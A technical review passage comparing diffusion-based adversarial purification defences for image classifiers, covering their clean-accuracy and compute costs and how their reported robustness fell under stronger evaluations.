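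Under PGD with EOT, FreqPure had 59.39% robust accuracy, compared with 55.82% for Lee and Kim's gradual schedule. On ImageNet at 4/255, it had 71.88% clean and 59.77% robust accuracy under PGD. Pei and colleagues list the gradual schedule at 46.59% in this setting, while Lee and Kim reported 42.15%. The FreqPure paper has no ablation under this stronger attack, so we don't know how much of either lead comes from the frequency steps.

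FreqPure also depends on attackers leaving the low frequencies mostly unchanged. Typical attacks do, but *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks that optimise changes to amplitude or phase directly. An attacker who knew the defence could put the perturbation into low-frequency amplitudes, which FreqPure copies into its estimate at every step. PGD could also find such perturbations if its gradients were accurate enough. Pei and colleagues computed their gradients through a substitute for the full reverse process, and acknowledge that computing accurate gradients quickly is still a problem when testing these defences.

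## What does purification cost in clean accuracy and computing time?

Purification lowers accuracy on unattacked images by about 3 to 11 percentage points and makes every classification slower. DiffPure made classification at least a hundred times slower, but recent purifiers need only one network call.

### Clean accuracy with and without the purifier

Measuring the loss in clean accuracy requires the accuracy of the same classifier without a purifier, which papers often leave out. Nie and colleagues report no undefended accuracies, so the first 95.30% in the table comes from Hill and colleagues, who used a classifier of the same architecture. The results for the larger WideResNet-70-16 come from *ADBM*, which presents a diffusion model fine-tuned to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones. *ADBM* also re-tests DiffPure with five denoising steps of the deterministic DDIM sampler. The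 ImageNet results come from *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024), which presents a one-step purifier called OSCP.

| Dataset and classifier | Undefended | Purifier | With purifier | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.30% | Hill and colleagues | 84.12% | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.30% | ADP | 86.14% | 9.2 |
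| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.30% | DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | 89.02% | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 97.02% | ADP | 87.93% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 97.02% | DiffPure, five steps | 92.5% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 97.02% | ADBM | 91.9% | 5.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.55% | GDMP | 73.53% | 7.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.55% | DiffPure | 75.77% | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.55% | OSCP | 77.63% | 2.9 |
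| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 82.6% | OSCP | 77.6% | 5.0 |

DiffPure's own ImageNet results don't fit into this table. Nie and colleagues measured 67.79% with ResNet-50, which would be a drop of almost 13 points from 80.55%. But Lei and colleagues got 75.77% from DiffPure with the same architecture, so the two groups probably used differently trained classifiers, and the true drop is likely much smaller. Subtracting DiffPure's 71.16% for WideResNet-50-2 from the table's 82.6% has the same problem. For DeiT-S, Nie and colleagues report 73.63% with DiffPure but no baseline.

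On CIFAR-10, purification no longer clearly harms clean accuracy less than adversarial training does, contrary to what Yoon and colleagues expected. *ADBM* lists an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 with 93.25% clean accuracy, slightly above DiffPure's 92.5%. Training that network used about 50 million images generated by diffusion models. On ImageNet, however, DiffPure had higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained networks that Nie and colleagues compared it with.

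### Where the accuracy goes

Purification can erase a detail the classifier relies on, or turn the image into a convincing picture of another class. It can also keep the class intact but return an image unlike the classifier's training data, such as one that is blurred or still slightly noisy.

Purification loses a lot of detail. Lei and colleagues compared 1,000 ImageNet photographs with purified versions of attacked copies. The signal-to-noise ratios they report imply that both DiffPure and OSCP typically leave a colour value about 16 levels out of 255 away from the original, while the attack had moved it by only about 5. The purifiers therefore replace much of the fine texture with generated texture. This can make it harder to tell two breeds of dog apart, though it hardly matters for telling a ship from a truck.

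Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the purifier's randomness. In *ADBM*'s tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 denoising steps, clean accuracy was 90.49% with the random DDPM sampler and 93.50% with DDIM. DDPM fills in slightly different details on each run, and some of these details cause the classifier to mislabel the image. Averaging over several purified copies recovers some of this accuracy, but each copy requires another full purification.

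Retraining the classifier on purified images could help with unfamiliar inputs, because it would learn what the purifier's output looks like. But retraining can't restore details or class information that purification has erased. Hoang and colleagues retrained their classifier on a mixture of original and purified images, and PurSAMERE still had only 85.68% clean accuracy with the larger distance limit. Retraining therefore doesn't eliminate the loss of accuracy, and an operator might have to repeat it whenever the purifier changed.

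### Network calls and measured times

The number of network calls needed to classify one image is a rough measure of the computation required. The counts below follow from the published settings. The ADP count assumes that a run stops after eight steps.

| System | Network calls | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | 225,000 | 1,500 steps in each of 150 chains |
| Gradual schedule of Lee and Kim, CIFAR-10 | 4,700 | 470 steps in each of 10 runs |
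| ADP | 160 | 8 steps with 2 calls each, in 10 runs |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 150 | 150 steps |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 steps |
| ADBM | 5 | 5 steps |
| OSCP | 1 | 1 step |

These calls require different amounts of computation. Hill and colleagues used a small energy network, while DiffPure's networks are large because they were designed to generate images. Mei, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, put DiffPure's computation at 14.26 trillion arithmetic operations per image. That is almost 13,000 times the 1.12 billion needed by ResNet-18, a small classifier.

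Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on single images with an NVIDIA V100 GPU.

| Dataset and classifier | No purifier | t* = 0.05 | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.055 s | 5.12 s | 10.56 s | 15.36 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.062 s | 5.58 s | 11.13 s | 17.14 s |

Against ℓ∞ attacks, Nie et al. (2022) ran DiffPure with diffusion timesteps of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet, which made classification 190 and 276 times slower, respectively. They conclude that DiffPure is unsuitable for real-time tasks and suggest that faster samplers could help.

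Each denoising step takes about 0.1 seconds on both datasets, although an ImageNet image has 64 times as many pixels. The two networks differ, but the similar times suggest that much of the GPU's time goes to overhead rather than arithmetic. If so, purifying images in large batches would take far less time per image. Batching would help someone classifying a large collection, but not a robot that has to react to each camera image as it arrives.

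### Taking fewer denoising steps

The simplest way to speed up DiffPure is to take fewer, longer denoising steps. *ADBM* tested this on CIFAR-10 with the noise level fixed at $t^* = 0.1$. It used a strong attack, 200 steps of PGD at 8/255 with full gradients averaged over 20 random runs. The columns give the number of denoising steps.

| Sampler and measure | 100 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
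| DDPM, clean accuracy | 90.49% | 84.77% | 68.75% | 29.10% | 17.58% |
| DDPM, robust accuracy | 45.83% | 41.02% | 31.25% | not reported | not reported |
| DDIM, clean accuracy | 93.50% | 92.18% | 92.38% | 91.79% | 91.80% |
| DDIM, robust accuracy | 41.21% | 41.02% | 42.16% | 41.02% | 41.41% |

Using 100 DDIM steps instead of one adds less than two points of clean accuracy and no measurable robustness. A single DDIM step is the one-step denoising formula. At this noise level, the clean images it averages over are all similar, so the result is only slightly blurred and the classifier still classifies it well.

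*ADBM* attributes the difference between the samplers to the noise that DDPM adds. Step length probably matters too. A single step of length 0.1 with DiffPure's update formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.46 on the scale from −1 to 1. That is more than the 0.32 from the forward process, and no later step removes it. A sampler designed for long steps would add only as much noise as the remaining steps can remove. Lee and Kim's DDPM purifier also took five steps and had 44.77% robust accuracy at the same noise level, well above the 31.25% here, so a random sampler can work with few steps.

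Replacing 100 random steps with one deterministic step lowers robust accuracy by about 4 points, from 45.83% to 41.41%, and slightly raises clean accuracy. If the single step took 0.1 seconds, as on the V100, purification and classification together would take about 0.16 seconds instead of 10.56. Fine-tuning makes up for the lost robustness, as ADBM's own fine-tuned model had 91.5% clean and 45.7% robust accuracy with one step.

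### Distilling a diffusion model into one step

One-step denoising works less well with heavy noise, because many different images could then lie behind the noisy one and their average is a blur. A consistency model is a network trained to produce a sharp image in one step. It builds on the deterministic sampler, which follows a fixed path from each noisy image to a clean one. The consistency model $f$ has to give the same output everywhere along a path:

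$$f(x_t,t) = f(x_{t'},t')$$

At the lowest noise level, it must return its input unchanged. Together, these conditions make its output at any noise level the clean image at the end of the path.

To distil a diffusion model into a consistency model, the training procedure adds noise to a clean image and uses the diffusion model to move the noisy image a short way along its path. It then adjusts $f$ so that its outputs at the two points agree. Over many such pairs, the agreement spreads from low noise levels to high ones. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) notes that a consistency model can also learn without an existing diffusion model. The paper's method optimises the latent vector from which the consistency model generates an image. Each round of the search takes little computation because the model generates the image in one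 step, but the purifier still needs many rounds. *DBLP* (2025) also uses consistency distillation for purification.

OSCP purifies an image in a single pass:

1. An encoder compresses the image into the smaller representation used by Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.
2. The purifier adds noise to this representation, usually up to $t^* = 0.2$.
3. A consistency model removes the noise in one call, guided by a map of the edges in the input image.
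4. A decoder turns the result back into an image.

Lei and colleagues also train the consistency model on perturbations. Simply giving it attacked images would conflict with the rule that it must return its input at the lowest noise level, since it would then have to return the perturbation too. They treat the perturbation as part of the noise instead:

$$z_t^* = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,z + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,(\varepsilon+\delta)$$

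Here $z$ is the encoded clean image, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\delta$ is a perturbation from ten steps of PGD against a ResNet-50. As $t$ approaches zero, the noise and the perturbation both disappear, so the model learns to remove them together. Training OSCP this way is partly adversarial training. It requires attacks, labels and a classifier, although OSCP also worked with classifiers that weren't used in training.

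OSCP purifies an ImageNet image in about 0.1 seconds on a GPU that Lei and colleagues list as an NVIDIA F40. DiffPure takes about 11 seconds and GDMP about 9. At about ten ImageNet images per second, OSCP is too slow for full-rate video. It takes about 0.5 seconds to purify a face photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

It also loses less clean accuracy than DiffPure, and the edge map seems to be the main reason. In an ablation on 500 images, an ordinary distilled model had 75.0% clean accuracy, and adding the edge map raised this to 77.0%. Training on perturbations lowered clean accuracy slightly, with or without the edge map. The encoder and decoder seem to reduce clean accuracy very little, because with very little noise ($t^* = 0.02$) it was 81.2%, about the same as the undefended classifier's.

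The robustness results for OSCP are much less certain than its speed. Lei and colleagues report 74.19% robust accuracy for OSCP and 73.02% for DiffPure on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. Nie and colleagues had measured 40.93% for DiffPure when AutoAttack targeted the whole system, and 67.01%, close to its clean accuracy, when it targeted only the classifier. Lei and colleagues' DiffPure figure is much closer to the second result, so their attack on OSCP very likely targeted only the classifier too.

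In a separate adaptive test at 8/255, OSCP had 59.0% accuracy with ResNet-50 and DiffPure had 53.8%. With a vision transformer, OSCP had 34.1% and DiffPure had 16.6%. The attack took only ten steps and seems to have been weak, because Lee and Kim had measured 38.71% for DiffPure on ImageNet at half the perturbation budget. Lei and colleagues did not average over random runs because they considered a consistency model deterministic, but OSCP adds random noise before applying the model. They fixed the random seed, which makes an experiment repeatable but doesn't necessarily give every purification the same noise. OSCP may be more robust than DiffPure, but its accuracy under a strong attack could be far lower than 59%.

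### Purifying images on a mobile device

*LightPure* (Khalili, Bright et al., 2024) presents a purifier for cars, drones and robots, which have limited computing power and often run classifiers that their operators can't retrain. It adds noise in at most two large steps and removes it with one pass through the generator of a generative adversarial network. When a denoising step is this large, the possible clean images can form several separate groups, which the Gaussian steps of an ordinary diffusion model can't represent. A generator can learn to produce an image from one of these groups instead of a blend of them. Training uses a second network that scores how real the generator's output looks, along with a penalty for losing structural similarity to the original image.

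Khalili and colleagues report that on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for embedded systems, LightPure is up to 10 times as fast as diffusion purifiers and twice as fast as earlier purifiers that use adversarial networks. They also report slightly better accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. They say that diffusion purifiers take hundreds of milliseconds per image on such a device, so LightPure would take tens of milliseconds. But DiffPure took several seconds on the much more powerful V100, so the diffusion purifiers in their comparison probably used fewer steps or more efficient code. LightPure may therefore be more than 10 times as fast as the original DiffPure.

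Khalili and colleagues test LightPure using AutoAttack, with an attacker who knows the whole system, only the classifier, or neither part. They consider the second case the most realistic for mobile systems, but almost any purifier withstands that kind of attack, so the results for an attacker who knows the whole system are the ones to compare with other defences. AutoAttack should work better against LightPure than against DiffPure, because gradients through LightPure's single generator pass are easy to compute accurately.

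Smaller networks could save more time. *ADBM* leaves open the problem of shrinking the networks in current diffusion purifiers. Mei and colleagues expected smaller networks and fewer steps to ruin purification by lowering image quality. The one-step DDIM results suggest that fewer steps do little harm on CIFAR-10, but those experiments didn't use a smaller network.

Mei and colleagues trained a diffusion model to translate each image into a fixed pattern for its class instead of purifying it. This let them cut the network from 237 million weights to 9.4 million and the computation to 27 billion operations per image, about 1/500 of DiffPure's. But their model is a new classifier, so it can't protect an existing one.

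### Faster purifiers are easier to test

A short purifier also makes it practical to test with a strong attack. Lee and Kim's recommended attack needs 4,000 purifications per image, or about two million for 512 images. DiffPure takes 11 seconds per purification, so it would need about 260 days on one GPU, even before computing gradients. OSCP would need less than two and a half days. Testers can reduce both times by processing images in batches. A one-step purifier also needs far less memory for gradients, so testers can compute them through the actual system instead of using a shortened version or the adjoint method.

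Lei and colleagues finished their main evaluation in 3 hours, compared with 48 for GDMP, but their adaptive attack was still far shorter than the one *ADBM* used. A longer test would also need to account for OSCP's edge detector, which makes yes-or-no decisions about where edges lie and so lets almost no gradient through. A tester could replace the detector with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or add an attack that only queries the system, which would be practical at 0.1 seconds per query.

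## How have the reported robustness figures held up?

Most of the reported figures have dropped sharply in later tests. In DiffPure's original tests on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy ranged from 71% to 90% depending on the attack. Later tests using better gradients measured about 47%. *DiffBreak* reports 17% when an input counts as a failure if the defence fails on it in any of ten runs.

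### One purifier under seven tests

The accuracies in the table are for DiffPure at $t^* = 0.1$ with a WideResNet-28-10. The last comes from Lee and Kim, and the others come from the original evaluation.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 89.58% |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | 85.42% |
| AutoAttack's version of PGD on the purifier alone | 85.04% |
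| BPDA with EOT | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack's version of PGD on the whole system | 75.91% |
| Full AutoAttack on the whole system, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| PGD with EOT on the whole system, direct gradients | 46.84% |

The attack on the purifier alone was designed to change the purified image as much as possible from the input, without regard to its label. Each robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the lowest is the best estimate of DiffPure's robustness. The higher figures mainly reflect how weak the other attacks were.

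DiffPure became well known among purifiers for its reported robustness of 81.40%. Under the same kind of attack, Hill and colleagues' energy-based purifier had 54.90% and ADP had 70.01%. Stronger tests have since lowered all three figures, if we count the retrained version of the energy-based purifier, but the three methods still rank in the same order.

### What Lee and Kim changed

Lee and Kim asked whether the adjoint method gives a tester good gradients, whether AutoAttack is still the strongest attack when better gradients are available, and whether BPDA can match attacks that use them. They answered no each time. For DiffPure, the first two questions turn out to be linked:

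| Attack | Adjoint gradients | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64% | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | 74.38% | 46.84% |

PGD looked weaker than AutoAttack when both used adjoint gradients, but with direct gradients it lowered accuracy by 17 points more than AutoAttack did. Starting from AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, switching only to direct gradients lowered accuracy by 7 points, and switching only to PGD did not lower it. PGD took 200 steps in these tests and AutoAttack took 100, which may explain part of the difference.

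Lee and Kim therefore recommend using PGD with EOT instead of AutoAttack, and taking gradients directly through the whole purifier. If memory doesn't allow that, they recommend taking gradients through a shortened version of the denoising process rather than using the adjoint method. They estimate that a single experiment takes almost ten days on one A100 GPU, even with only 30 network calls per purification.

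The next table compares the old kind of test with the new one. GDMP is the purifier that uses the attacked image as a guide.

| Purifier | BPDA with EOT | PGD with EOT, direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |

Lee and Kim ran the BPDA tests themselves and got results close to the published ones for ADP and DiffPure, so the drop comes from the attack and not from a failure to reproduce the defences. They didn't need a shortened version for ADP because it takes at most eight steps and the exact gradient fits in memory.

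GDMP's robustness figure fell the most, and a second comparison suggests that its guidance caused the drop. Lee and Kim tested the same purifier without guidance, with squared-error guidance and with SSIM guidance.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA with EOT | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

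SSIM guidance adds six points of clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by more than 31 points under the stronger attack. This loss doesn't show up under BPDA, where the three versions look equally robust. A purifier that keeps more of the input also keeps more of the attacker's perturbation.

Defences without diffusion models had similar problems. DISCO, which predicts a clean colour for every pixel, had 47.18% robust accuracy under BPDA but zero when the attack used its true gradients. SODEF adds a layer meant to make nearby inputs settle at the same point. The classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy without it. SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the test used adjoint gradients, but the figure was 49.28% with direct gradients, so the defence had made the classifier slightly less robust.

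### Later evaluations

*DiffAttack* (2023) lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. *DiffHammer* (2024) found that mainstream purifiers could not withstand an attacker who submits the same image ten times. *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025) concludes that current diffusion purification is not a viable defence.

Four tests that scored DiffPure on a single run found similar robust accuracy on CIFAR-10: 46.84% in Lee and Kim, 46.88% in *DiffAttack*, 45.83% in *ADBM* and 48.05% in *DiffBreak*. The tests used different code, and some took gradients through the full purifier while Lee and Kim used a shortened version, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any single result. The true figure could still be below 46%, especially since the *DiffBreak* attack took only ten steps.

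*DiffAttack* reports nine robust accuracies for DiffPure, and all of them correspond to whole numbers of images out of 64. If the test set had only 64 images, the standard error is about 6 percentage points.

This matters most for ℓ2 attacks, where the evaluations disagree. At a budget of 0.5, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 79.45% in Lee and Kim's tests but 64.06% in *DiffAttack*. The 15-point gap is rather large to be chance, even with 64 images. DiffPure's ℓ2 robustness, which seemed to have survived re-testing, is therefore uncertain too.

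### Poor gradients and too few random runs

Lee and Kim provide the clearest evidence against the adjoint method. They ran DiffPure's deterministic sampler with ten long denoising steps, few enough to compute the exact gradient. Accuracy under PGD with EOT was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. Only the gradients differed, so nearly half of the apparent robustness came from errors in the adjoint gradients. The long steps probably made these errors worse.

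A method that is exact in principle can still give wrong gradients if the code has mistakes, and *DiffBreak* describes several in earlier implementations. In some of them, rounding made the recomputed denoising steps use slightly different times from the original ones. The code for guided purifiers also left out the input's effect on the output through the guidance. *DiffBreak* repeated a test by Liu and colleagues with corrected gradients and the same number of attack steps and random runs. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 30.86%, about 25 points lower than they had reported.

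The missing guidance gradient matters most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Without that gradient, a tester has almost no information about how the input affects the output. MimicDiffusion's published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. *DiffBreak* restores the gradient and reports 25.78%, even though labels were decided by majority vote over 128 purified copies of each image.

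*DiffBreak* also includes a theorem about why these attacks work, though the paper's measurements are more convincing than the proof. Arguments for purification often depend on the purifier producing only natural images of the correct class, which requires an accurate score. The score comes from a neural network, and an attacker can search for inputs that exploit its errors. The purifier may then produce a realistic image of the wrong class. The theorem's wording is odd because it has the attacker optimising the network's weights, which never change.

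Averaging gradients over too few random runs causes a different kind of error. Suppose gradients from separate runs have an average cosine similarity of 0.1, where 1 would mean they all point the same way. A gradient from one run then has a similarity of about 0.32 to the true average gradient. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 0.83, and averaging 128 raises it to 0.97. In practice, Liu and colleagues found that using ten runs per step instead of one lowered GDMP's robust accuracy from 53.13% to 40.97% and DiffPure's by a similar amount.

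Averaging gradients over more runs removes random error but not systematic error, so it helps only if the individual gradients are right on average. In DiffPure's original tests, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks stopped falling at five runs per step. That plateau may reflect an error shared by all the gradients, so it doesn't show that the test was thorough.

Researchers disagree about whether diffusion purifiers need specially designed attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that different runs can have different weaknesses, so averaging over all of them gives the attack no useful direction. *DiffBreak* compared their attack and *DiffAttack* with the standard one, using its own gradients for all three. With a majority vote over ten copies, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 38.28% against Wang and colleagues' attack and 39.45% against each of the other two, a difference of three images out of 256.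 For DiffPure, at least, accurate gradients seem to matter more than a specially designed attack.

### One failure or many tries

The attacks so far say little about what happens when someone can submit the same image repeatedly. Suppose the purifier leads to a wrong label in 5% of runs for a particular attacked image. A test that purifies the image once will count it as robust 95% of the time. An attacker with 20 independent tries succeeds with probability

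$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or about 64% of the time. With ten tries the chance is 40%.

Wang and colleagues ran unattacked CIFAR-10 images through DiffPure ten times. Accuracy averaged 90.98% per run, but only 76.56% of the images were classified correctly every time. If every image had the same 9% chance of being misclassified on each run, only about 39% would have been classified correctly in all ten, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of difficult images.

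An attack increases the share of images whose result varies between runs. Wang and colleagues found that, at a perturbation size of 8/255, 46.3% of attacked images fooled DiffPure in some runs but not in others. Measuring robustness with a single run therefore overestimated robustness against ten tries by 17.9 points.

*DiffBreak* reports results under two scoring rules. The strict rule counts an image as robust only if all its purified copies get the right label, while the other uses the majority label. It uses ten copies per image on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, with the usual ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with full gradients, except in entries marked BPDA.

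| Dataset, purifier and classifier | All copies correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16, BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, DeiT-S | 21.09% | 32.81% |

The scoring rule affects measured robustness as much as the attack's gradients do. Under the strict rule, even a crude attack like BPDA lowers DiffPure's robust accuracy to 32.81%. Much stronger attacks lower it only to 47% when the tester scores one run.

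The strict results probably overstate an attacker's chance of success with ten tries. The tester checks all ten copies at every step of the attack and stops at the first failure. Over 100 steps, the attack gets up to 1,000 chances, and a single random error counts as a success. The same image might fail if a real attacker submitted it ten more times. Hill and colleagues checked apparent successes with 150 fresh chains because of this problem.

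A fairer test would finish the attack first and then score the final image on fresh runs. The repeat of Liu and colleagues' test did this with 20 runs per image, and its figure of 30.86% is probably a better estimate of robustness against an attacker with a limited number of tries. The repeat used a smaller classifier and only 20 attack steps, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 17.19%.

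### Is averaging an answer?

Defenders can reply that a system can take a majority vote over several runs. If an image fails in 5% of runs and the system votes over 11, the chance that at least six fail is about one in 170,000. Even with 20 tries, the attacker would succeed only about 0.01% of the time.

Voting makes errors more likely for an image that fails in more than half of its runs. At a failure rate of 60%, the same vote gives the wrong label 75% of the time. Strong attacks produce many such images, which explains why Lee and Kim found that averaging raised clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same, and why DiffPure's 39.45% under a majority vote is no better than its single-run results. Averaging does protect against an attacker who retries until a run fails by chance, though it takes more computation.

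Another reply is that these tests all assume too strong an attacker, one with access to the weights of both the purifier and the classifier and enough computing time to differentiate through thousands of purifications. An operator who keeps the models private and limits queries faces a weaker attacker. Wang and colleagues use the example of a login system, where the attacker needs only one success, and *DiffBreak* notes that such a system would typically block someone after about ten attempts.

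Many systems have no such limit. *DiffBreak* points to spam and phishing filters, where a sender can keep trying without the filter connecting one attempt to the next. A query limit also doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the system and can test images privately until they find one that it misclassifies in most runs. Assuming that the attacker has the weights is realistic for purifiers that use public diffusion models, as DiffPure does, though the attacker would also need the classifier or a close substitute. Knowledge of the random draws is a much stronger assumption, and none of the results in this section's tables depend on it.

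### Where purification stands beside adversarial training

The DiffPure paper claimed that its method beat adversarial training under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim tested both kinds of defence with PGD and AutoAttack. The fairest comparison uses each system's lower robust accuracy, because the strongest attack on an ordinary network may be weak against a purifier. The table lists clean accuracy and then this lower figure for CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network in each row is the most robust one in their comparison, and some of these networks were trained with additional data. The gradual schedule is Lee and Kim's own purifier.

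| Budget and classifier | Adversarial training | DiffPure | Gradual schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.51% / 63.38% | 90.07% / 46.84% | 90.16% / 55.82% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.22% / 66.56% | 90.43% / 51.13% | 90.53% / 56.88% |
| ℓ2 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 91.79% / 78.80% | 91.41% / 79.45% | 90.16% / 83.59% |
| ℓ2 0.5, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.74% / 82.32% | 92.15% / 82.97% | 90.53% / 83.75% |

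Under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training gives robust accuracy 15 to 17 points higher than DiffPure and 8 to 10 points higher than the gradual schedule. On SVHN, the best adversarially trained network had 60.90% robust accuracy, compared with 49.65% for the gradual schedule. The reported figures for the more recent purifiers NADD and FreqPure are both a little over 59% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT, below the 63.38% in the first row.

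The ℓ2 results look better for purification. Lee and Kim still conclude that adversarial training is more robust on CIFAR-10, because they compare the two methods under PGD, where the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had 85.05% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that network's accuracy to 78.80%, so their comparison overstates its robustness. But if the 64.06% reported in *DiffAttack* is closer to DiffPure's true robust accuracy, adversarial training is ahead under ℓ2 as well.

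On ImageNet at 4/255, purification first appeared to be ahead of adversarial training. Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 42.15% for the gradual schedule and 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50, but their attack took only 20 steps on this dataset. Later tests reversed the result for DiffPure. With a WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure reached 29.69% even with a majority vote, while an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 had 38.14% under AutoAttack on RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended models. With DeiT-S, the difference was smaller, at 32.81% for DiffPure against 35.50%. DiffPure still had higher clean accuracy with the WideResNet-50-2, at 77.02% against 68.46%.

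FreqPure's 59.77% on ImageNet would put purification far ahead again, but that test used a substitute for the full gradient, and similar substitutes have inflated earlier results. The adversarially trained networks in these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier. Training on millions of diffusion-generated images has since improved such networks, so the gap under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 is probably wider now than the table shows.

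## Does purification hold against kinds of attack it was not designed for?

A diffusion purifier trains without attacks, so its training doesn't favour one kind over another. Nie and colleagues therefore claim that it can defend against unseen threats. But the rest of the design still makes assumptions about the attack, so a purifier can handle some forms of attack badly. Someone has to choose the noise level $t^*$, and the best value depends on how much the attack changes the image. The denoiser also removes only what clean images seldom contain.

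### Three attacks with one noise level

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier and $t^* = 0.125$. They used AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and with an ℓ2 budget of 1, and the pixel-moving attack StAdv at a strength of 0.05. For comparison, they copied the published results of several adversarially trained networks. One of these networks used perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues designed to defend against unseen attacks. This method limits its training attacks by how visually similar the image stays to the original, as measured by a neural network, instead of by a norm.

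| Defence | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Training on one attack gave little protection against some of the others. The network trained on StAdv had almost no accuracy under either norm-based attack. Perceptual training gave more even results, but it was less accurate on each attack than the network trained on that attack. DiffPure was at least as accurate on each attack as the network trained on it, though its 1.1-point lead under StAdv is within sampling error.

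The timestep of 0.125 is a compromise between the best values that Nie and colleagues found for each of the three kinds of attack, so the attacks were not entirely unforeseen. Someone who tuned the purifier only for small ℓ2 attacks would have chosen less noise and probably had less protection against StAdv.

The ℓ∞ result is probably much too high, since re-tests with slightly different settings lowered DiffPure's accuracy by about 24 points. Lee and Kim report a different ℓ2 accuracy for DiffPure than *DiffAttack* does. The StAdv figure apparently still comes from the original evaluation, which used adjoint gradients. If better gradients lowered it by 24 points too, it would be 31%, well below perceptual training's 46.4%. DiffPure's accuracy would still vary less across attacks than that of the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, but DiffPure would no longer lead on every attack.

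Purification may also have trouble with warps. Suppose an edge separates a grey level of 0.2 from one of 0.8. Moving the edge by a tenth of a pixel changes the pixel on the edge by 0.06, or about 15/255, while flat areas stay the same. The change is large where the image has detail, but the result still looks like a natural image with its edges in slightly different places. A denoiser that has learned what clean images look like is therefore unlikely to move the edges back.

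### Common corruptions

Tests with ordinary image damage avoid the problem of weak attacks, because fog and blur are made without gradients. Yoon and colleagues tested ADP, their score-network purifier, on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The digital group in the table contains contrast changes, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

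| Corruptions | No purifier | ADP, no initial noise | ADP, initial noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 42.37% | 84.58% | 84.68% |
| Blur | 72.74% | 73.12% | 75.52% |
| Weather | 86.23% | 86.39% | 77.98% |
| Digital | 78.83% | 78.89% | 73.42% |
| Average of all 15 | 71.89% | 80.49% | 77.45% |

Without initial noise, ADP gains 8.6 points on average, but about 8.4 of them come from the three noise corruptions. It changes almost nothing on blur, weather and digital corruptions. Adding initial noise helps a little more with blur but lowers performance by eight points on weather corruptions and five on digital ones.

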